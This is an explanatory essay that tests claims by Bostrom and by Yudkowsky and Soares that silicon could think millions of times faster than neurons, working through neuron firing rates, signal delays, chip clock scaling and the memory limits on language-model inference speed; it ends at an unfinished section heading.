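# Silicon and neurons: estimating the speed and scale advantages of machine intelligence

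## The claim that silicon can outthink neurons

A neuron, the signalling cell of the brain, sends at most a few hundred electrical pulses a second, while a transistor, the basic switch of a computer chip, can turn on and off billions of times a second. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have concluded from this difference that once a machine can think as well as a person, it could think thousands or even millions of times faster. The mathematician John von Neumann had already compared neurons with the electronic parts of the 1950s. The best-known recent versions of the comparison come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), and from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

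Following their arguments takes a little vocabulary from neuroscience and a little from chip design.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron has three main parts. Thin branches called dendrites collect signals from other cells, the cell body combines them, and a long fibre called the axon carries the neuron's own signal away. Most neurons in the brain are small, but elsewhere in the body a single axon can be as long as a leg, according to Science News Explores' *What is a neuron?*

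The signal is a spike, a brief electrical pulse. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) explains how one arises. Pumps in the cell's outer membrane keep different concentrations of charged atoms inside and outside the cell, which produces a small voltage across the membrane. If incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow in, and the voltage briefly jumps. The jump travels down the axon to a synapse, the junction with the next cell.

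At a typical synapse, a small gap separates the two cells. The pulse stops at the gap, but it can trigger a release of chemicals that diffuse across, bind to receptors on the receiving cell and raise or lower its voltage. Neuroscientists summarise the size of that effect as the synaptic weight, which changes with the past activity of both cells.

A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it sends per second, measured in hertz (Hz). Each neuron fires when its own voltage reaches the threshold, with no central clock to set the rate. Carlsmith cites a count of about 86 billion neurons in the adult male brain, give or take 8 billion.

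### Transistors, clock cycles and FLOP

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. Intel's *The Transistor’s Pre-History* describes the common type, in which current can flow between two terminals only while there is a sufficient voltage on a third, the gate. Engineers combine transistors into logic gates, which compute simple functions such as AND, OR and NOT. They combine logic gates into circuits that do arithmetic (an adder can take fewer than 30 transistors), and combine such circuits into a processor with billions of transistors.

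A regular timing signal, the clock, keeps all this switching in step. One beat is a clock cycle, and the clock rate is the number of cycles per second. A 3.2 gigahertz (GHz) chip goes through 3.2 billion cycles every second. The amount of work done in each cycle varies. Intel notes in its guide to clock speed that one instruction may take several cycles, and that several instructions sometimes finish within a single cycle.

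People who compare whole computers usually count arithmetic operations. A FLOP, short for floating point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs per second. A single FLOP involves many simpler logic operations, so a transistor switching once, a clock cycle and a FLOP are three different things.

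### The claim in numbers

Bostrom's figures come from a list of ten advantages that digital minds would have over biological ones, which AI Impacts reprints as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. The first is the speed of the parts. Bostrom puts the peak rate of a neuron at about 200 Hz and the rate of a modern microprocessor at about 2 GHz:

2,000,000,000 ÷ 200 = 10,000,000

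That is seven orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Bostrom also concludes that, with parts this slow, the brain cannot use much more than a hundred steps in a row, and perhaps only a few dozen, for anything it does in under a second. It makes up for this by doing a great many things at once.

The second advantage is the speed of signals between the parts. Spikes travel along axons at 120 metres per second or less, while processors can communicate by light, at 300 million metres per second. The ratio is about 2.5 million, and Bostrom turns it into a limit on size. Suppose that a signal must be able to go from any part of a system to any other and back in under 10 milliseconds. It then has 5 milliseconds each way, and in that time a spike covers 0.6 metres. A sphere 0.6 metres across has a volume of about 0.11 cubic metres, so a brain that meets the condition can be no larger. For an electronic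 system Bostrom gives 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, the size of a dwarf planet. (That is a sphere roughly 1,050 kilometres across, which fits signals at about 70 percent of the speed of light in a vacuum, close to what glass fibre allows.)

Much of the rest of the list concerns advantages other than speed. Skull size and energy supply limit how many neurons a brain can have, whereas an operator can keep adding computers to a warehouse. Machines can hold more in memory and do not tire. Their software is easy to edit and copy, and copies could pool what each has learned. Bostrom was more reserved about total computing power. He wrote in 2014 that the brain still compared well with digital computers, although the best supercomputers had come within the range of plausible estimates of the brain's computing power.

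Bostrom's simplest example of such speed is a whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage in which Bostrom describes an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a biological brain. It reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed equal about four and a half years of uninterrupted thinking, so the thesis example is reasonable. At a million times the speed of a brain, an emulation would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The outside world would seem almost frozen to a fast emulation, and a friend's falling teacup would appear to take hours to reach the carpet. Bostrom offers both speedups as examples and does not derive them from the ten-million-fold gap between the parts.

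Yudkowsky and Soares do attempt a derivation. They start from transistors that switch a billion times a second and neurons that fire a hundred times a second, and then make an allowance for the possibility that a spike does more than a switch does. Suppose that reproducing the work of one spike takes 1,000 transistor operations, one after another. Then:

10⁹ ÷ 10² ÷ 10³ = 10⁴

The machine still thinks 10,000 times faster than the person. The speedup is the switching rate divided by the product of the firing rate and the number of sequential steps per spike. Bostrom's figures of 2 GHz and 200 Hz give the same speedup at 1,000 steps per spike. The advantage falls to 100-fold at 100,000 steps per spike and disappears at ten million.

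*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that the 1,000 counts steps in sequence and does not limit how many transistors work in parallel at each step. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine hundreds of transistors that represent the state of one neuron and change state 1,000 times during each spike, with every change depending on the one before. They regard this as generous to the brain. The figure is not an estimate of what it would take to simulate a real neuron down to its chemistry, and it leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. They say there is no consensus on that part, but they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand transistor flips in series. The calculation is meant to show what physics permits for "the abstract work of human-style thinking", with present transistors as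 a lower bound. Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) rejects the inference from clock rate to speed of thought.

### Four meanings of "faster" and "more powerful"

Aircraft show how a system can be ahead on one measure and behind on another. TidBITS's *Bandwidth and Latency* compares Concorde, which carried 100 passengers at about 1,350 miles per hour, with a Boeing 747, which carries 500 passengers at about 500 miles per hour. A single traveller covers the roughly 3,450 miles from New York to London in about two and a half hours by Concorde and almost seven by 747. To move 1,500 people, one Concorde needs 15 full flights and 14 empty returns, about 74 hours in the air, while one 747 needs three full flights and two empty returns, which take under 35 hours.

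Latency is the time a single operation or answer takes from start to finish, like the length of one traveller's journey. Throughput is the total work done per unit of time, including work done in parallel, like the number of travellers who arrive per day. Size is the amount of equipment. An airline that buys a second 747 doubles its throughput without shortening anyone's flight. TidBITS makes the same point about networks, where adding slow links in parallel carries more data but doesn't deliver the first piece any sooner. The last quantity is the quality of the software, which corresponds to the route in this example, since a 747 that flies straight to London arrives before a Concorde that goes by way of Cape Town.

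Whether latency or throughput limits a mind depends on whether the work can be split up. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with Sudoku in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. In an easy puzzle, many blanks can be filled in independently, so extra processors help. In a hard one, each blank depends on the others, so the solver has to work through a long chain of steps in order. A batch of easy puzzles and one hard puzzle may need the same total computation, but extra processors speed up only the batch. The time needed for the hard puzzle depends on serial speed, the number of steps per second when each step needs the result of the one before.

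Most real tasks are a mixture, and a formula known as Amdahl's law covers them. As Sotala (2012) gives it in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, if a fraction *f* of a program can run in parallel, then *n* processors speed it up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

If nine tenths of the work can run in parallel, 1,000 processors give a speedup of 9.9, and no number of processors can give more than 10. But Sotala cites the computer scientist John Gustafson's point that in practice people tend to use extra processors on bigger problems. The parallel part accounts for most of the growth, so the extra hardware may produce a more detailed answer in the same time. Sotala suggests that for a mind this could mean something like a larger working memory, with more trains of thought at once.

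A mind with twice the serial speed of a human brain might experience two seconds for each of ours, and a mind only 10 percent faster would gain more than a month each year.

The ability to copy digital minds is an advantage of scale. Sotala points out that a person needs two or three decades of upbringing and schooling before doing much productive work, while a digital mind could be duplicated quickly for the price of the hardware to run it. But copies are not a full substitute for speed. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel would be only a little faster than one. Bostrom similarly distinguishes a speed superintelligence, which does what a person does but faster, from a collective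 superintelligence, which consists of many lesser minds working together. His third type, a quality superintelligence, can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all.

Carlsmith estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain, but repeats throughout the report that the estimate assumes the right software, which may be very hard to create. Creating software can also take far more computing than running it. One image-recognition program in the report uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

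### The steps of an estimate

A sound estimate keeps these quantities apart and takes them in an order that lets each result feed the next.

1. Time the parts. How many times faster is a chip's basic operation than a neuron's? This needs measured rates for both, including how fast signals travel between parts. Bostrom's answer is 10⁷.
2. Convert component speed into speed of thought. How much sooner would a machine finish the same piece of thinking? The answer depends on how many steps the machine must take in a row, and how long each really lasts. In the calculation by Yudkowsky and Soares, the factor of 1,000 does this job.
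3. Compare size. How much computing can each side bring to bear in total, at what cost in energy, and how many copies could run at once? Here the units are FLOP/s, watts and numbers of minds, and a lead in any of them is a lead in throughput.
4. Find the software. What program would make the hardware think, and where would it come from? Researchers might copy the brain's own methods or arrive at different ones, and the choice affects the earlier steps, because a different program needs a different number of operations.
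5. Measure its improvement. How quickly do better methods reduce the computing needed for the same result? The answer is a rate, such as a factor per year, and it may change once AI systems do part of the research.
6. Apply the limits. Where do the gains stop? Physics bounds how fast signals can travel and how little energy a computation can use, and mathematics bounds how far some problems can be split up or shortened, whatever the hardware.

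## Timing neurons and chips

Bostrom's ratio of ten million divides a processor's clock rate by a neuron's peak firing rate. Other figures would have been just as accurate. A neuron in the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, may fire hundreds of times in a second when it is most active, but its long-run average seems to be about one spike a second or less. A transistor can switch in around ten trillionths of a second, but the chip's clock cycle is twenty to fifty times as long.

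### How often a neuron fires

After a neuron spikes, the channels that let sodium ions into the cell close and stay closed for a millisecond or two. During this refractory period, even a strong input cannot set off another spike. The model neurons in *Different resting membrane potentials in posterior parietal cortex and prefrontal cortex* have a refractory period of 2 milliseconds for pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, and 1 millisecond for interneurons, which mostly inhibit their neighbours. These conventional modelling values would cap firing at 500 and 1,000 Hz, respectively.

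Real cortical neurons stay somewhat below the cap. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016), in *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, tested slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from 24 patients, most of them with epilepsy. They injected current into single neurons for half a second at a time, raising it until the spikes became too small to count. The 92 fast-spiking interneurons reached 338 Hz on average over the half second, and the shortest gap between two spikes corresponded to 453 Hz. Fast potassium channels bring the voltage in these cells back down quickly, which makes their spikes very narrow, about 0.27 milliseconds wide. Cells with narrower spikes could fire faster. Some neurons outside the cortex exceed these rates. *Presynaptic ATP Decreases During Physiological‐Like Activity in Neurons Tuned for High‐Frequency Transmission* cites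 fibres in the cerebellum of mice and cats that fire at up to 1,000 Hz.

But these cells are specialized. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) reports that cortical neurons in monkeys performing a task reach about 100 spikes a second, at least briefly. Bostrom's 200 Hz is therefore a reasonable estimate of the peak rate for the cortex as a whole, but a very poor estimate of the average rate.

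Electrodes implanted in people typically record average firing rates of 0.1 to 1.4 Hz in the cortex, although some studies report 4 to 7 Hz. *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain* collects these figures and also describes recordings during sleep in which pyramidal cells averaged about 0.3 Hz and interneurons about 2 Hz. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* estimates 0.1 to 2 Hz. It argues in part that electrodes miss the neurons that rarely fire, perhaps 90 percent of the total, so many published averages should be about ten times lower.

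A tenfold correction may be too large. Levenstein and Okun (2022), in *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*, agree that an experimenter who moves an electrode around in search of activity will find the busiest cells. But they cite recordings from mouse cortex that avoid this bias by using glass pipettes placed right beside individual cells, and only 14 of those 106 neurons were practically silent. Most of the others fired slowly and a few fired a great deal, so the slower half of the neurons produced only about 4 percent of the spikes. The figure of "about 1 Hz" also does not carry over to other species, since the curve that Levenstein and Okun fit to the mouse neurons implies a mean of about 8.5 Hz among those that were not silent.

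Lennie reached a low human average by a different route, from the energy supply. The calculation starts with how much glucose the human cortex burns, converts that into molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, and subtracts what the cells need for upkeep and for holding their resting voltage. About 3.9 × 10²⁰ molecules a minute remain to pump ions back after spikes. Each spike uses about 2.2 × 10⁹ of them, and the cortex has about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons:

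3.9 × 10²⁰ ÷ 60 ÷ (2.2 × 10⁹ × 1.9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second

When Lennie set every uncertain input to favor low energy use per spike, his estimate of the average firing rate the cortex can sustain rose only to 0.94 Hz. Later work suggests that his best estimate is somewhat low. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a recent review, concludes that the older budgets overstated the energy needed to restore the ions after a spike. For the rat, *Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates* found that spikes needing less energy raise the sustainable average from 4 to 6.8 Hz. The same proportional correction would raise Lennie's best estimate to about 0.3 Hz, still well below 1 Hz. If a strong signal means ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, Lennie's energy budget can sustain one in only 1 of every 312 cortical neurons at a time.

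### From one neuron to the next

A neuron that fires once a minute can still pass a signal on within milliseconds when the right input arrives, so the time for one step of brain computation must be measured separately from the firing rate.

Part of that time is spent on chemical transmission across the synapse, which takes 150 to 500 microseconds at body temperature, according to *Extracellular detection of neuronal coupling*. In the same experiments, the whole interval between a spike in one neuron and the spike it triggered in another, including travel along the axon, averaged 1.4 milliseconds at 36 °C and about 1.8 milliseconds at 30 °C.

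Most neurons need several inputs before they fire, and they can add up inputs that arrive at slightly different moments. The cell membrane stores charge and slowly leaks it, so the voltage change from each input fades gradually. The time constant of this decay is the membrane's capacitance divided by its leak conductance. The textbook values for a pyramidal cell, a capacitance of 0.5 nanofarads and a leak of 25 nanosiemens, give 20 milliseconds, and typical interneuron values give 10. *In vitro characterization of intrinsic properties and local synaptic inputs* reports a measured mean of 15 milliseconds for pyramidal cells in the motor cortex of macaques. With that constant, an input retains 37 percent of its effect after 15 milliseconds and 14 percent after 30. A strong burst of simultaneous inputs can push the cell over its threshold much sooner, so a single step takes from a millisecond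 or two to about 20 milliseconds.

Distance adds further delay, which depends on the axon. In a bare axon, each patch of membrane has to charge up and open its channels before the next patch can follow. Many axons are wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulator with regular gaps. The voltage change spreads quickly under the insulation, and only the membrane at the gaps has to regenerate the spike. Signal speed in a myelinated axon is roughly proportional to the axon's diameter, but a skull has room for only a few thick axons.

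Thin bare axons in the cortex conduct at around 0.2 metres per second, the figure that *Cortical dynamics in hand/forelimb S1 and M1 evoked by brief photostimulation* uses for the mouse. Estimates for signals that spread sideways through the cat's visual cortex run from 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second, according to *Synaptic connections formed by patchy projections of pyramidal cells*. For the myelinated connections of the human brain, van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, used 74 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes on the surface of the brain. They gave a short electrical pulse at one place and timed the first response at another. In adults, signals covered the long connections at 3 to 6 metres per second and the short ones at 2 to 3. (Their times run to the peak of the response, so they include some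 delay at the synapse.)

Some axons are faster: *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* mentions cortical axons in monkeys that conduct at up to 27 metres per second, and nerve fibres 10 micrometres thick in the cat's limbs and body that reach about 50 metres per second. The thickest fibre it reports in human cortical tissue measured 9 micrometres. Such fibres are uncommon, however. *White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow* (Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured four major bundles in 17 people and found mainly slow connections, with a few fast ones.

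Bostrom's figure of 120 metres per second applies to the body's fastest nerves and overstates the speed of signals within the brain. At 5 metres per second, a signal takes 30 milliseconds to travel the 15 centimetres of a long cortical fibre. Light is 60 million times faster than such a signal, compared with 2.5 million times at Bostrom's figure. Bostrom's condition of a 10-millisecond round trip would also limit a system with 5-metre-per-second axons to 2.5 centimetres across, so most long-range exchanges in a human brain already take longer than 10 milliseconds.

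### The 100-step rule

These timings put a limit on how the brain can work. In *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982), the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard noted that people can recognise a picture or understand a word in a few hundred milliseconds, while a neuron needs a few milliseconds for each basic operation. Suppose that a person sees a picture and names it in half a second, and that one neuron takes 5 milliseconds to respond to another:

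500 ÷ 5 = 100

The brain performs about 100 sequential steps in that half second. This estimate is rough because it depends on the time assumed for each step. The 1.4-millisecond interval between linked spikes would give about 350 steps, while a full 20-millisecond summation at each stage would give only 25. The eye's response and muscle movement also take up part of the half second, which leaves fewer steps for recognition. In 1996, Simon Thorpe and colleagues lowered the limit by flashing photographs at people for 20 milliseconds and asking whether each contained an animal. Brain recordings for pictures with and without animals differed after about 150 milliseconds, or 30 steps of 5 milliseconds.

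A program on a single processor core can run through a billion instructions in half a second. The brain has time for only about 100 sequential steps in that period, so it must spread the work across many neurons at once. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) uses an average firing rate of 0.7 Hz and 86 billion neurons. At those values, the brain produces about 30 billion spikes in half a second, or about 300 million per step.

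The rule does not show that 100 machine instructions would be enough to recognise a picture. By Lennie's count, an average human cortical neuron makes about 17,500 synaptic contacts, and one arithmetic unit would need thousands of operations to combine that many signals. The rule also does not cover slower thinking. A minute of mental arithmetic is long enough for 12,000 steps of 5 milliseconds, and the person can use the result of each stage in the next.

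### How fast a transistor switches and how fast a chip runs

The simplest logic gates on a modern chip take roughly 10 picoseconds to respond, a rate of 100 billion operations a second. No large processor runs at 100 GHz, though, because in each clock cycle a signal must pass through a chain of gates and the wires between them, then settle in a storage circuit. The slowest chain limits the clock speed. A 5 GHz processor has a cycle of 200 picoseconds, enough for about 20 gate delays.

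Clock rates rose for decades, then almost stopped growing. Intel's 8086 processor ran at 5 megahertz in 1978, and the company's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz (GHz) in 2004, 760 times the rate. Most of the gain came from smaller transistors, and some came from designers dividing the work into shorter steps, with fewer gates per cycle. Intel's Core i9-14900KS of 2024 reaches 6.2 GHz in short bursts, only 1.6 times the Pentium 4's rate twenty years earlier. Server processors mostly run at 2 to 4 GHz. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) of the kind that AI companies use, has a maximum rate just below 2 GHz.

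Heat explains the change. Every time a circuit switches, it charges or discharges a small capacitance, and the power this uses is approximately

*P* = *C* × *V*² × *f*

where *C* is the capacitance, *V* the supply voltage and *f* the clock rate. (A fuller version multiplies by the share of circuits that switch in a given cycle.) In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens if engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage by the same factor. Take a factor of 1.4. Capacitance and voltage both fall by 1.4, and the smaller transistor can switch 1.4 times faster. The power per transistor then changes by

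(1 ÷ 1.4) × (1 ÷ 1.4)² × 1.4 ≈ ½

Twice as many of the smaller transistors fit on the same area, and each uses about half the power, so the chip gives off no more heat than before. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, and while it lasted, each generation of chips could be denser and faster within the same power limit.

It depended on the supply voltage, which fell from 5 volts around 1990 to a little over 1 volt in the mid-2000s. There it reached a limit set by how transistors turn off. Some current leaks through a transistor even when the gate voltage is below the threshold for switching on, and lowering the threshold by 60 to 100 millivolts increases the leakage about tenfold. The size of that voltage step comes from the heat energy of the electrons and does not shrink with the transistor. A chip with a very low threshold would waste much of its power while idle, but one with a higher threshold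 needs a higher supply voltage to switch quickly.

With *V* fixed, the same shrink leaves the power per transistor unchanged:

(1 ÷ 1.4) × 1² × 1.4 = 1

Each new generation still put twice as many transistors in the same area, so the heat doubled. Designers could no longer raise the clock rate with every generation without overheating the chip or paying for extreme cooling. Raising the clock rate of an existing design is worse because it usually requires a higher voltage too. Power then grows with roughly the cube of the clock rate, so doubling the rate takes about eight times the power, while adding a second processor core at the old rate only doubles the power.

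So designers spent the extra transistors on parallel hardware. They put several cores on one chip, widened the arithmetic units so that one instruction could act on many numbers, and enlarged the caches, which are fast memories that keep data close to the cores. Designers took this approach furthest in GPUs. The Pentium 4 of 2004 had 125 million transistors. An H100 GPU has 80 billion, which make up almost 17,000 small arithmetic units and, as Olin-Ammentorp notes, 50 megabytes of second-level cache. It has 640 times as many transistors as the Pentium 4 and about half its clock rate.

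### Von Neumann's comparison, then and now

Von Neumann (1958), in *The Computer & the Brain*, compared the neuron with the vacuum tube and the early transistor on speed, size and energy. He chose to measure speed by the time until a part is ready to act normally again, including recovery. This was about 15 milliseconds for a neuron and between 0.1 and 1 microsecond for a tube or transistor in a large machine. He measured size by how densely a machine could pack its parts, and energy by the power each part gave off as heat.

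The table below repeats the exercise. The neuron's 3 milliseconds correspond to the 338 Hz that Wang and colleagues measured. Its other figures come from dividing a brain's 1.3 litres and 20 watts among 86 billion neurons. The chip figures are for a server with eight H100s, which occupies about 154 litres and draws about 10 kilowatts at full load. The transistor count includes those in the server's GPUs but not those in its separate memory chips, since von Neumann also treated memory separately.

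| | Neuron, 1958 | Tube or transistor, 1958 | Leader in 1958 | Neuron, now | Transistor, now | Leader now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per action | 15 ms | 0.1–1 µs | artificial, by 10⁴–10⁵ | 3 ms | 0.5 ns | transistor, by 6 × 10⁶ |
| Volume per part | 10⁻⁷ cm³ | 10–100 cm³ | neuron, by 10⁸–10⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ cm³ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ cm³ | neuron, by about 16 |
| Power per part | 10⁻⁹ W | 0.1 W (transistor), 5–10 W (tube) | neuron, by 10⁸–10⁹ | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ W | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ W | neuron, by about 70 |

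Von Neumann divided neurons' size advantage by their speed disadvantage and concluded that they could perform about 10⁴ times as many actions as artificial parts of the same total volume or power. The same calculation now favours transistors by a factor of about 10⁵, but it overstates their advantage by treating one neuron as equal to one transistor. Von Neumann warned that counting synapses might be more appropriate, and guessed that this could multiply the number of basic parts in the brain by 10 to 100. Lennie's figure of 17,500 contacts per neuron would make the correction much larger.

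He also argued that small, slow parts favour a machine that does many things at once, while large, fast parts favour one that does things in sequence. He therefore expected brains to be highly parallel and computers much less so. He warned that one arrangement cannot always replace the other, because some operations need the results of earlier ones. His prediction about brains has held up well, but computers have since become more parallel as their parts became tiny and their clocks stopped getting faster.

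Von Neumann also considered precision. Nerves often signal the strength of a stimulus by their firing rate, usually between 50 and 200 spikes a second in the cases he discussed, and such a signal can carry only two or three decimal digits. Computers of the time worked with ten or twelve, because small errors add up and grow over a long series of calculations. Von Neumann reasoned that if the brain gets by with two or three digits, it cannot be running long series. His example was the retina, which reorganises the image from the eye in just three synaptic steps. The advantage of a rate code is that losing a spike changes the message only slightly, while losing a digit can ruin a number. About a quarter of a century later, Feldman and Ballard also concluded that the brain takes few steps in a row, but they argued from reaction times rather than precision.

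### Which figures to divide

Each number in the next table is a correct division of a chip rate by a firing rate.

| Firing rate | GPU clock, 2 GHz | Fastest processor clock, 6.2 GHz | Single gate, 100 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 Hz (Lennie's average) | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 3.9 × 10¹⁰ | 6.3 × 10¹¹ |
| 1 Hz (rounded average) | 2 × 10⁹ | 6.2 × 10⁹ | 10¹¹ |
| 200 Hz (Bostrom's peak) | 10⁷ | 3.1 × 10⁷ | 5 × 10⁸ |
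| 453 Hz (fast-spiking peak) | 4.4 × 10⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁸ |

The largest ratio is about 140,000 times the smallest. A writer can make silicon's advantage look three orders of magnitude larger by choosing an average neuron instead of a busy one, and a reader who sees only the ratio can't tell which neuron was used.

For latency, the right figure for the brain is the time one step in a chain takes. At 5 to 10 milliseconds per step, the brain manages 100 to 200 steps a second. The low average firing rate does not slow this down, because the chain runs through whichever neurons do fire. Bostrom's 200 Hz is therefore a sensible choice if it means steps per second rather than how often a typical neuron fires. The matching figure for a chip is its clock rate, because no complete processor runs at a gate's 100 GHz.

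A throughput comparison should use average rates for both neurons and chips. A chip's clock rate overstates its average switching rate because most transistors do not switch in every cycle. If a tenth of them do, a 2 GHz chip averages 200 million switches per transistor per second. The ratio to a neuron firing at 1 Hz is then 2 × 10⁸, a tenth of the figure in the table.

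## Converting component speed into speed of thought

A chip's clock runs about ten million times as fast as the brain's steps, but that ratio carries over to thinking only if both need the same number of steps in a row. In general:

speedup = (chip steps per second ÷ brain steps per second) × (brain steps per task ÷ chip steps per task)

Yudkowsky and Soares guess at the second factor by allowing 1,000 transistor operations per spike. Ege Erdil argues in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that this factor cancels almost all of the speed advantage for the language models people actually run.

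### Erdil's 50 tokens a second

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. To write one token, a standard model makes a forward pass, running data through all its layers. In each layer it multiplies a list of numbers, which represents the text so far, by large tables of fixed numbers called weights or parameters. A layer can't start until the one before it has finished, and the model can't start on the next token until it has produced the current one.

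Erdil counts how long the links of this chain take on an Nvidia A100, a GPU with a clock rate of 1.41 GHz. Fetching a number from the nearest cache takes about 30 clock cycles, and from the next cache 200 to 350. Once the cost of starting each operation comes on top, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or 6,300 cycles. One large enough to use the chip's arithmetic units efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A large model has around 100 layers with at least two such multiplications in a row in each:

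100 layers × 2 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

At 20 milliseconds per token, each user gets 50 tokens a second. The GPU can serve many users at once, but this doesn't generate text any faster for each of them. Erdil concludes that clock rate is a poor guide to how fast an AI thinks, and that throughput is the better basis for comparison.

The structure of the argument is sound, but the 100-microsecond figure assumes a multiplication that keeps the chip busy. An operator who cared only about one user's waiting time could let some arithmetic units sit idle. At 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, the same 200 steps would take 0.9 milliseconds, or about 1,100 tokens a second. Memory prevents an ordinary GPU running a large model from reaching that speed.

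### The memory ceiling

Most of a GPU's memory is on separate chips beside the processor. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, while an H100 GPU has only 50 megabytes of second-level cache. The GPU therefore has to fetch nearly all the weights again for every token. If the model has *W* bytes of weights to read and the memory delivers *B* bytes a second, the reading takes *W* ÷ *B* seconds, so for one user

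tokens per second ≤ *B* ÷ *W*

Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, gives the figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on an H100. The weights come to 16.06 gigabytes and the memory bandwidth is 3,350 gigabytes a second:

3,350 ÷ 16.06 ≈ 209 tokens per second

Reading the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds, 300 times as long as the arithmetic. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, so a token requires about 16 billion FLOP, which an H100 can do in roughly 16 microseconds.

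A model also has to reread stored results from earlier tokens, known as the KV cache, which lowers the H100's ceiling to about 205 tokens a second for a text of 2,048 tokens. Chen measured 30 percent of that, or about 62 tokens a second. On the L4, a cheaper GPU, the same model ran at about 14 tokens a second, 78 percent of a much lower ceiling. The H100 has eleven times the L4's bandwidth but ran the model only a little over four times as fast.

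Chen blames the time the host computer spends launching each small operation on the GPU, which faster memory does not reduce. To test this, Chen recorded the sequence of operations for a similar model and replayed it as a single unit. The H100 sped up by 26 percent and the L4 by 3 percent, as expected if Chen is right. But the H100 still reached only about a third of its ceiling, so launch time cannot explain the whole shortfall.

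Larger models need more than one GPU, and spreading the weights over many chips adds up their bandwidth. It also adds waiting, because the chips must combine their partial results several times in every layer. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study by Nvidia researchers, calculated what this does to Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. They assumed three exchanges per layer at 1.5 microseconds each. The model has 126 layers:

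126 × 3 × 1.5 microseconds ≈ 0.57 milliseconds

At the memory bandwidth of current GPUs, their calculation gives this model 86 tokens a second on eight chips and 776 on 128, so sixteen times the hardware gives nine times the speed. Even with infinitely fast memory, 128 chips could not exceed about 1,760 tokens a second. This is the same chain of steps that Erdil describes, except that each step takes about one microsecond instead of 100.

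### How operators move the ceiling

Batching means serving several users with one read of the weights. Suppose 32 people use Llama 3.1 8B on one H100, each with a text of 2,048 tokens. Each pass then reads 16 gigabytes of shared weights and 8.6 gigabytes of KV caches, which takes 7.4 milliseconds. Each user's maximum speed drops from 205 to 136 tokens a second, but the maximum for all users combined rises to about 4,350. With longer texts or more users, the caches outgrow the weights. Several studies that *SLIM* (2026) cites identify the caches as the main bottleneck at large batch sizes.

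So increasing throughput costs less than increasing serial speed. For a 70-billion-parameter model with short texts, Davies and colleagues calculate that reducing each user's speed by about a tenth yields nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt. Prices reflect the same trade-off. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a mode that ran its Claude Opus 4.6 model 2.5 times faster for six times the normal price (Willison, 2026). A speed of 50 tokens a second is therefore partly a commercial decision.

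A second method is to keep the weights on the processor itself. Cerebras, a chip company, makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer, about the size of a dinner plate. Its WSE-3 holds 44 gigabytes of memory beside the arithmetic units, and Cerebras (2026) gives its bandwidth as 21 petabytes a second. For Llama 3.1 8B the formula then allows

21,000,000 ÷ 16.06 ≈ 1.3 million tokens per second

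When Cerebras opened its service in August 2024, the model ran at about 1,800 tokens per second. The limit set by memory bandwidth was now too high to constrain the model, and delays between successive operations presumably determined its speed.

Speculative decoding attacks the chain itself. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass, which takes little longer than writing one token because the weights have to be read only once. The large model keeps the guesses up to the first wrong one and supplies the correct token there. If each guess is right with probability *a*, independently of the others, and the small model makes *k* guesses, the average yield per pass is

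(1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) ÷ (1 − *a*)

If the small model guesses four tokens ahead and each guess is right 80 percent of the time, the large model averages 3.4 tokens per pass. The output is the same as the large model would produce alone. The speedup is greatest on easy stretches of text, which the small model can predict. On a hard step, the large model is back to producing one token at a time.

### The replies to Erdil, and the results since

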